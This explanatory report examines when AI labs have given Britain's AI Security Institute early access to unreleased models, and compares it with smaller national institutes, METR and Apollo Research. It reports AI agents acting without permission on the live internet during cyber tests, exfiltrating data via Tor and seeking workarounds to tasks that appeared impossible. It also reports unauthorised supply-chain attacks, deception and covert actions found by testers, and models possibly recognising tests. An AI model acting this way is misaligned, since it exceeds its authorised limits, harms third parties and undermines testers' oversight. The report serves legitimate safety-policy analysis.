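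When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said its own tests showed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the institute reported that in simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. The institute's result would have been more useful to OpenAI before the launch, when the company could still have retrained the model.

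## When have labs given the institute access, and when have they held it back?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain early access to their models in June 2023, when the government employed hardly anyone who could test them. They were slow to keep the promise, but by spring 2026 the institute was testing a model that almost nobody else outside the United States could use. In September 2026, Anthropic launched its most powerful model without giving it to the institute first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. The institute's budget and testing staff were much the same that month as in the spring, so they cannot explain the interruption.

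### The promises of 2023

The chief executives' joint statement of May 2023 did not mention sharing models. Less than three weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak said at London Tech Week that the three labs would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Priority access could mean generous usage limits on a product already on sale, and Sunak did not say how many models the labs would share, or when.

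The government still had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, so the British testers' skill can't have been why the labs made the promise. The labs may have hoped the testers would become good, since £100 million was a lot of money for a new team, but pleasing a prime minister offered a more immediate benefit. The heads of all three labs had also just signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It would have looked odd to refuse a friendly government that believed their warning and was planning a summit on the subject.

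The institute was the first government-backed AI safety body in the world, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), so a lab that wanted to be seen working with a government tester had few other options. At Bletchley in November 2023, a larger group of companies agreed with governments on a plan to test new models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding, and the institute still had only 23 technical researchers three months later.

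### Slow and partial access in 2024

In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know more about the institute's tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if a test found a risk. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

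Clark had a point, because testers need time to find problems, but if they start early they examine a version that the lab will go on changing. The lab also has to give outsiders secure access to the model, one of its most valuable secrets, and spare engineers to answer their questions during some of its busiest weeks. If it does this for Britain, other governments may ask for the same.

The institute's inexperience probably made the labs less willing to make the effort to give it access. But Google DeepMind gave it more access than the American labs did, even though they all dealt with the same small team. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it has more reason to want the goodwill of British ministers, and its staff could easily meet the testers. One company is weak evidence, but the quality of the testers cannot explain why one lab gave them more access than another.

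Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had published its first test results. In May, 16 companies had made new safety commitments at a second international summit, which Britain co-hosted in Seoul. The institute's progress or the summit could explain Anthropic's decision, and Politico's embarrassing story may have contributed.

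The British and American institutes published their first joint reports on pre-release tests in November, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December, on OpenAI's o1. The reports came out about four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so the public could not read the findings until the models were in use.

A British law on AI also looked more likely in 2024 than it did a year later. Shortly after taking office that July, Peter Kyle told executives at big technology companies that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length public body. If the labs gave the institute access mainly to head off this bill, they should have given less as the bill became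 less likely.

Labs became more generous with access. By July 2025 ministers were saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems, yet two months later Anthropic described its closest cooperation with government testers so far. Ticong noted that the testers had received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, configurations that customers never see, early safeguards and internal security information. Fear of a new law may have helped at first, but the institute's growing skill better explains why access kept getting deeper. Its technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and early 2026.

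### Agreements and their terms

Politics still played a part in those years, because ministers were also making wider deals with the same companies. According to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025), the government signed its first such agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 and said it would seek similar partnerships with other leading AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed agreements later that year.

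| Date | Companies | What they offered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | "Early or priority" access for research and safety |
| November 2023 | A larger group of developers | Testing with governments before and after release |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Work on AI in public services and science |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Work on public services and investment, and technical information for the institute |
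| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Models, data and ideas for joint research with the institute |

Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, agreeing to share proprietary models and publish joint reports. The research subjects include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects people socially and emotionally. A company that signs such an agreement probably values the institute's scientists, because it has to give them its own researchers' time. But these memoranda are usually not legally binding, and permission to study one Gemini model does not give the institute a right to test the next one before launch.

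The tests also depended on the labs' goodwill. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the two governments in 2025 as voluntary collaboration. Neither the institute nor the labs seem to have published a contract setting out how much notice a lab must give, how long a test may last or what happens if a lab changes its mind. The institute could therefore have excellent access to one model but no right to object if the lab withheld its successor.

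### Early access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a small group of organisations instead of putting it on sale. The institute had early access, according to *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm attributes the institute's involvement to governments' wish for independent verification of Anthropic's claims about the model.

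Britain then sought more than test results. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reported talks on letting British companies, especially financial firms, use the model under supervision. The arrangement would go through the institute, and Britain would be the only country outside the United States to have one.

This is the best evidence that the institute's skill mattered in getting access. Anthropic was choosing a few outsiders to trust with a model it considered dangerous, and the institute had a simulated network attack ready that no earlier model had finished. Anthropic also needed a credible outsider to answer the sceptics. The talks about banks, however, concerned who could use the model rather than who could test it, and the institute may have been involved because it was the part of the British government that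 already knew Anthropic well.

### A summer of restrictions and an accident

In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) attributes the restrictions to the US Commerce Department's concern that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The US lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

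Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, but Ticong reported that the institute could test it. Almost no one else outside the US had access. Neither Anthropic nor the US government has said whether Anthropic asked permission for this or assumed that a safety test by an ally did not count as foreign use.

In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. The warning was about the economy and national power, but it soon applied to safety testing too.

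The institute then gave Anthropic its own reason for caution when AI agents in the institute's cyber tests acted without permission on the live internet. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. Anthropic counted such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about one in five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission in one of 35 runs.

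The institute accepted part of the blame in its *Incident Report* (2026). As a "trusted testing partner", it could switch off the labs' cyber filters, but it had no system for watching the runs as they happened. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that the task appeared to the agent to be impossible within the intended limits. The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks.

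By 31 August Anthropic had restarted the outside cyber tests that it paused after the accident, but on new conditions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had asked every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Run the tests in a sealed environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers first work out whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes beyond its task.
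- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task in principle, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for another way.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do, as an instruction rather than a description of the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each run, and end the run if the model breaks the limits.

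These seem to be the most detailed terms that a lab has published for testers of its unreleased models. They are sensible, and the institute had already promised to do much of this itself, but they give a company some say in how a government tests its product. The institute had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, so a test without it may understate what a criminal could do with the model.

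### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the institute the model beforehand, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT called this the first time a lab had kept a major model from the institute before launch. If Politico's 2024 reporting was right, the FT's claim can be true only of the period since labs began giving regular early access.

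The institute could still try Fable 5.1, as any customer could. Anthropic released it on the same day as Mythos 5.1, and it runs on the same underlying model but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 does for approved users. The institute could not see how well the model did the blocked work, and it had missed the chance to report faults in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

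Anthropic gave no public reason. Jones quoted its launch announcement, in which the company said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. The institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar limit, so the US-only limit is not a full explanation.

The July accident could explain the difference. Anthropic restarted outside cyber tests around the time of the launch, and the institute may not yet have met the new conditions. This would also fit OpenAI's behaviour. Its model had caused much less trouble in July, and in the same week OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, as the Cabinet Office told reporters.

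But the accident is a poor explanation for the rest of what happened. Anthropic's conditions concern cyber tests, so it could have let the institute run its other tests, such as those on biology. Anthropic did use other outside testers, and credited METR with findings on how far its new models could speed up AI research. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no part in the accident. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but TNW reported that it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Being outside the United States seems to have mattered more than having made a mistake in July.

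British officials suspected the same, and feared that American labs were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the decision "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no serious British strategy could rely on the institute beyond the next two years. TNW's article was more cautious, suggesting that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and that the next launch would show whether it was a policy.

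### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Neither company would comment, but because the report has sources in both governments, there is little reason to doubt that Washington made the request.

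The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is very good at hacking may find weaknesses in government networks, and the first government to use it can fix its own weaknesses before anyone else knows about them. On this reasoning, the institute's skill could even count against it, because a cautious official might want to delay access for a foreign team that can get the most out of a model's hacking ability and works closely with its country's intelligence agencies.

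The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Astra test seems to contradict that, but American testers may have finished with Astra before British testers began. Washington was asking to go first, and the institute could still test a model before release if the lab left enough time. Labs may often have left too little time, because launches were only weeks apart.

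Politico, Bloomberg and Reuters all reported that the White House had asked the companies to stop sharing, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them to stop. None of the reports mentions a formal legal order. A lab could probably have refused, but Anthropic had good reason not to, because it had seen in June that the US government could cut off its foreign customers.

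Accounts also differ on which models Washington's request covered. Politico and Bloomberg referred to new models in general, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to three models that the companies had launched on 22 September. If Kelly was right, Washington must have asked before that date, and the story became public only after the institute had missed its chance to test those models before release.

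| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Apparently not, but only Kelly names it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not, but only Kelly names them |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. The institute's director, De Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but there seems to be no similar report about OpenAI, and the institute was still publishing results on Astra on 28 September.

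It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher wrote that it did. Politico made the weaker claim that the decision was a sign Anthropic was going along with the request. Neither account gives the date of Washington's first request, so Anthropic might have acted on it, or guessed what the administration wanted before anyone asked. Its launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government, which fits both possibilities. Either way, American policy explains the decision better than anything the institute did, although the July accident may have made it easier for Anthropic.

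Google DeepMind's position is even less clear. The reports of the request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. When the Telegraph reported the reversal in October, it listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again, according to Butcher. That would mean the institute had lost access to them. But no report names a Gemini model that Google DeepMind held back, and the journalist could have listed the three best-known labs without checking each one. Google DeepMind has an American parent but is headquartered in London, so if it did hold back a model, ownership mattered more to Washington than where the lab's researchers work.

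### Why did Washington change course?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's account and gave no reason for the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately reply to Reuters.

The Cabinet Office later announced that tests of the latest models were under way, following work with developers and the US government. This makes the reversal more believable, but it does not quite prove that testing before release had resumed, because the "latest" models could already have been released.

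The institute and Anthropic were still working on the same problems, and on 23 October they published separate investigations of the July accident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have had better training, or they could have detected that they were being tested. A tester afraid of losing access might have kept such a disagreement private. But the investigations also show only that cooperation continued, since the institute may not have needed unreleased models for the comparison.

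The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the model launched on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public. Nobody has published the dates on which officials made and withdrew the request, so the interruption could have been shorter or longer than either figure.

The only public explanation for the reversal is a Telegraph report, passed on by Butcher, that it followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. That is plausible, and Burnham had also met Trump in New York on 22 September. But the report appeared the day before Narayan gave a major speech on AI security, and a British source would have had an obvious reason to credit him.

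The US government may have changed course for its own reasons. It had asked for time to test the models and secure its systems, and by October it may have done enough of both. Its attitude to AI safety was also changing. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters described the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international safety work.

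British legislation might also have played a part, though no source makes that connection. According to the Telegraph, Narayan was about to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. If American officials knew that Britain was preparing tougher rules, they may have wanted to remove a grievance first. The government still sought wider powers over AI companies a week after access was restored.

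The value of the institute's work is another possible reason, and the hardest to check. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in September that the institute had more overall capacity than the US centre. If American officials agreed, they lost something useful by keeping models from it. Its 28 September report on Astra, published while the request was apparently in force, showed what it could find. Narayan may have used such results in his lobbying, but no official on either side has said publicly that he did, or that the institute's findings influenced the decision.

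### What expertise could and could not do

In the September episode, the institute lost access to new models while its budget and testing teams stayed the same, which makes this the nearest thing to an experiment on its standing. Stan noted that Bloomberg still considered the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Money and expertise were not enough to protect its access from a decision in Washington.

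The institute's expertise may still have mattered. American policy changed in this episode while the institute stayed the same, so the episode cannot show what would have happened to a much weaker institute if the policy had not changed. A weak institute might never have received Mythos Preview in April or been exempted from the American limits on Mythos 5, and the White House would then have had no reason to ask anyone to keep models from it.

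The earlier record suggests that skill mattered more. The labs made their first promises when the government had almost no testers, and some took a year or more to act on those promises. They gave the institute deeper access as it grew, even when British ministers had lost interest in a law. Diplomacy also grew in those years, through summits and commercial agreements, so it is impossible to say exactly how much skill and diplomacy each contributed. But a prime minister's goodwill alone does not explain why Anthropic showed the testers early safeguards and internal security information, since it had a practical reason to do so only if it expected them to find weaknesses.

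The White House could stop this cooperation without disputing the institute's competence, and as far as anyone knows it did not dispute it. If the White House's concern was that American systems should be safe first, finding more faults in Mythos 5.1 would not have addressed it. The institute could only wait for the US tests to finish or for ministers to change the White House's mind.

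## What access do smaller national institutes and independent testers get?

If labs grant access based on testers' skill, small national institutes should get little and the best private testers should get a lot. The record fits this fairly well. None of six smaller national institutes appears to have tested an American lab's model before release, while METR and Apollo Research have done so several times without government backing. But the six institutes differ from Britain's in much more than skill, so their lack of access is weaker evidence that skill matters than it seems.

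### Six national institutes

Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, Australia and France each have a public AI safety body, but none can compel an American lab to hand over a model. "Undisclosed" in the table may only mean that a figure is included in a parent organisation's accounts.

| Country | Latest yearly budget | Technical staff | Computing power | Published evaluations of frontier models | Known access before release |
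|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion (£44 million), a one-off sum | 31 staff of all kinds | No dedicated test system in April 2026 | None of its own | None |
| South Korea | Undisclosed | About 30 | Undisclosed | Some results from tests after release | None by August 2026 |
| Canada | C$10 million (£5.4 million), a five-year average | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None of its own | None |
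| Singapore | About A$11 million (£5.7 million) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None of its own | None |
| Australia | A$7.4 million (£3.8 million), a four-year average | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None of its own | None |
| France | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None of its own | None |

The Japanese figures come from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute. At the plan's exchange rate of about 200 yen to the pound, the ¥8.8 billion is two thirds of the British institute's £66 million. It is 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. The ¥8.8 billion also came from a supplementary budget, so it may not recur, and some of it will pay another organisation to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

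Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the government's new AI strategy also pledged C$50 million to the institute. This may be the original sum announced again, but if it is new money over a similar period, it doubles the yearly budget.

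The figures for Australia and Singapore come from ADM+S, an Australian research centre. It gives Australia's budget as A$29.4 million over four years, close to the A$29.9 million that SoftwareSeni's *Australia's AI Safety Institute explained* quotes from the National AI Plan. France's institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing public bodies under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, which helps explain why it has no separate budget figure.

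The column on published evaluations relies partly on South Korea's science ministry. It told Money Today (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026) that the other five countries had published no government evaluations of commercial models and that Britain had published only two, both with the United States. By then the British institute had published its own results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the ministry was using either an old list or a narrow definition. Its claim about the other countries may have the same fault, although Japan's government has confirmed it for Japan.

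### Does more money bring more access?

Britain's institute has the largest known budget of the seven and by far the most technical staff, and it is the only one with regular access to models before release. Japan's Cabinet Office counted about 200 people at the British institute in September 2025, 90 of them specialists, with a target of 300. That makes its technical team about three times the size of South Korea's.

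Computing costs probably do not explain the gap. Fully examining one model might cost roughly £265,000 in computing, so even Australia's institute could pay for a few examinations each year. Skilled staff are harder to find, and several of these institutes have never tried to build a testing team like Britain's.

Canada's institute has a first budget of C$50 million, of which C$27 million goes to outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, The Logic reported. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The remaining C$23 million comes to C$4.6 million a year for policy staff, international work and government research projects.

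Canada is only now setting up a laboratory to test advanced models. A National Research Council Canada job advertisement, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, offers up to C$168,192 (about £91,000) to the person who will establish and run it. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000. If Canada spent the whole C$4.6 million on salaries of C$168,192, it could employ 27 people, with almost nothing left for computers or offices.

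Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in April 2026 that the country's AI institute lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and had mostly produced guides for companies. The institute relied on work from national research laboratories and had recently begun to hire private firms. One of them, NEC, built a program that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful material, and the institute published the program under its own name.

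An institute in that position has little to offer a lab before a launch, but Anthropic signed a memorandum with it in October 2025, on the day the company's chief executive visited Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. She thanked Anthropic for cooperating on safety and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. The two sides agreed to share information, develop tests and exchange views on future technology. Anthropic evidently did not require a skilled testing team before signing, but the memorandum did not commit the company to sharing unreleased models.

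### Cases that break the pattern

South Korea's institute has much more testing experience than Japan's. It had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, including tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Money Today. The British institute had tested just over 30 models by April. These counts don't measure how thorough the tests were, but the Korean institute can clearly run evaluations. Even so, it had never received a model before release.

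Money Today reported that South Korea had no legal or official channel through which a company could submit an unreleased model, and the science ministry would not say whether it planned to create one. Labs may never have refused South Korea's institute early access. If the institute has not asked for it, the lack of access does not show whether labs respect its work.

Japan could provide a better test. In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at the country's institute, explicitly to match Britain. The Cabinet Office plans to reach 60 in the 2026 financial year and 100 within about three years, while building a test system and then using it on frontier models. The ruling party wants developers worldwide to bring their models to the institute before release, and has proposed paying the institute's experts more than ordinary civil servants.

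Japan's institute currently has a large budget but no known access to models before release. This doesn't yet count against the idea that resources lead to access, because the money arrived recently and the institute has not yet used it to build a testing team. If the institute has 100 capable staff in 2028 and labs still give it no access before release, that will be much stronger evidence against the idea.

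After meeting OpenAI's chief executive in March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine the company's model, CKOM reported. In February, a shooter had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying conversations but had not alerted the police.

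In April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Later that month he said the process was not finished (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). Public anger seems to have got a small institute a promise of internal information that its technical reputation had not secured. But the promise concerned safety procedures, which are much less sensitive than an unreleased model.

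Canada also got access to a restricted model without going through its AI institute. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reported that the government's access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre could use the model to find weaknesses in the Canadian systems it protects, which is a different purpose from checking whether the model is safe to release.

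Singapore has a close relationship with OpenAI, but it seems to involve little testing. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to the country under a memorandum with its government. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment* lists three areas of cooperation: applied AI, training people and making AI widely available. A government can therefore be a valued partner without receiving models to examine, perhaps because it did not make testing part of the deal.

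### What else sets Britain apart?

The institutes started at different times and do different jobs. The table includes agreements that governments signed on behalf of their institutes.

| Country | Started | Main work | Safety agreements with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Japan | February 2024 | Guides and testing tools for businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI |
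| Singapore | 2024 | Research and testing methods | None known |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Tests after release and support for companies | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Canada | November 2024 | Research grants and government projects | Cohere, a Canadian developer |
| France | 2025 | Coordination of existing public bodies | None known |
| Australia | Announced in late 2025 | Testing and support for regulators | Anthropic |

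Britain's early start gave it time to learn. Its institute had been testing unreleased models for more than a year when Australia announced its own. Labs also had more reason to help the first government that asked than they have to help a seventh, because they could help shape how such testing worked.

The institutes' mandates matter too. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations share responsibility for Japan's institute, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), and its executive director is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. South Korea's institute opened with eight staff. Its director stressed at the time that it was "not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean companies expand abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. British ministers also said their institute was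 not a regulator, but they made testing the most advanced models its main job from the start.

An institute's working language could help or hurt its access. American engineers can use tests in English without translation. But labs have fewer people who can judge whether a model gives dangerous or offensive answers in Korean, so a Korean institute can offer something unusual. The Korean institute's new agreements reflect this. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) reported that South Korea and Anthropic would assess misuse in a Korean-language context and attack autonomous agents to find their weaknesses. The institute can do most of that work after a model goes on sale.

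Anthropic opened its South Korean office the day before it signed its agreement with the country, and it also has offices in Japan and Australia. It may have signed agreements with all three countries as much to find customers as because of their institutes' abilities. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's institute, which was only a few months old. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also take part in joint evaluations. Neither phrase commits the company to a date before launch.

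All six countries are friendly with the United States, but some are closer than others. Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States and Britain through the Five Eyes alliance. Japan, South Korea and France are military allies, while Singapore is a close partner without a mutual defence treaty.

Being a US ally did little to protect foreign users' access to new models in June 2026. OpenAI limited an early release to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), and Anthropic shut down two models for everyone because it could not reliably keep foreign nationals out. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #77* that OpenAI had limited its release at the US government's request so that officials could assess the model. Ally status may still help an institute get an exception, as Britain's did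 for Mythos 5, but most allies seem not to have received one.

### Why seven countries cannot settle the question

Canada and Australia speak English and share intelligence with Washington, so those advantages are not enough to win early access. Hosting a summit is not enough either, because South Korea co-hosted one in 2024 and France hosted the next in 2025. This counts against the idea that labs gave Britain access mainly because it convened governments, although Britain held the first summit and the labs made their promises to it beforehand.

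Being trusted with secrets by Washington may be necessary for access even if it is not enough by itself. If labs require both that trust and skilled testers, Canada would fall short on skill, and a skilled institute in a less trusted country would also be turned away, on security grounds. None of the seven countries has a skilled institute but lacks Washington's trust, so the comparison cannot show whether trust matters.

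The larger problem is that only one of the seven institutes has regular early access, and it is unusual in many ways. It has the biggest budget and the most testers, it is the oldest, and it is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters. Any one of these traits would perfectly predict which institute has regular early access. Even if labs had picked an institute at random, they would have had a one in seven chance of picking the one with the biggest budget.

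Access can also lead to funding. A finance minister is more likely to pay for a testing team if labs already send it models, and good researchers are more likely to join it. Britain promised its taskforce £100 million before the labs promised access, but the institute's growth since then may be partly a result of that access.

An institute that changed in one respect and little else would be a more useful case than more countries copying the whole British approach at once, which would not help much. Japan's institute may become such a case if its staff triples while its mandate and alliances stay the same.

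### Sharing tests, tools and languages

The smaller institutes can do more together than alone. All six belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. The other three of its ten members are the United States, the European Union and Kenya. The network was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the new name puts more emphasis on measurement.

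In a joint test, the members agree on a set of questions and a way to mark the answers. Each institute then translates the questions into its own languages, runs them on the same model and has fluent speakers check the results. If ten institutes each prepare one language, each gets results in ten languages for little more work than testing one. The checks can also reveal faults in the method, such as an automatic marker that marks answers wrongly in one language but not in another.

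Canada prepared the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu parts of tests led by Singapore and Britain, according to its innovation department. It also helped to publish joint results at the Paris summit in February 2025. One of these tests covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone could download. The institutes could therefore test them without a lab's permission, but only after their release.

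Shared software saves small teams from writing their own. The British institute gives away Inspect, and the Japan AI Safety Institute has released an evaluation tool with its own test questions, described in *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The Japanese tool follows that institute's guides for businesses, so a Japanese company can use it to run the checks the guides recommend.

Some institutes focus on subjects where they can contribute something distinctive. Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's research on convincing fake images, sound and text. South Korea has worked on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 30 of its researchers held a four-day workshop on the subject with 11 Americans in January 2026, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The Americans included people from the State Department, two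 national laboratories and the US centre. Contacts like these could give South Korean testers some of the security knowledge that labs lack, though probably less than a Five Eyes member would receive.

Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that South Korea's institute also planned to spend much more in 2026 to expand testing and work more closely with private groups such as Scale AI, an American data company. Working with private firms is a quick way to gain experience, and a firm that already works for the labs may also be able to introduce the institute to them.

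The British and Australian institutes have an agreement, as do the Australian and Canadian ones. Canada has also put C$1 million into a partnership with the British institute on AI alignment. An agreement with Britain could let a new institute learn from experienced testers, borrow their tests and avoid repeating their mistakes. But it cannot require the British institute to share an unreleased model, because the model belongs to the lab. Australia can expect at most a briefing on the test results, and only if the lab lets Britain share them.

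### METR and Apollo Research

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small research group. The team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before both models came out in March 2023, two months before the labs' chief executives met Rishi Sunak. So the labs let outsiders test unreleased models before any government had a testing body. But the team did not get the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further to see what else it might do.

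The testers had personal connections as well as skill. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, had both worked at OpenAI and knew the people who decided who got access to the model. Several of the British institute's senior staff later had similar connections.

METR had a few dozen staff in 2025. In October 2024 it announced funding of about $17 million (£13 million) from the Audacious Project, which raises money from large donors. That is more than Canada and Australia together spend on their institutes in a year, but much less than Britain spends on its institute. METR accepts computing credits from labs but no payment for its evaluations.

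METR's access deepened over time. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 for about four weeks before the launch in August 2025, showed it the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how the company had developed the model. In 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic had METR study its new models but withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute.

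Apollo Research began in London in 2023. In 2025 it had about 20 staff and was funded mainly by charitable grants. It specialises in scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. OpenAI let it test the o1 model before release in 2024. The next year Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice when it launched the model and said it had since largely fixed the problem.

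OpenAI went further in joint research in 2025 with Apollo, an organisation about a fifth the size of the British institute's technical team. OpenAI trained versions of its own models to follow rules against secret actions, and Apollo helped to design the tests. On those tests, the o3 model acted secretly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. The researchers acknowledged that part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

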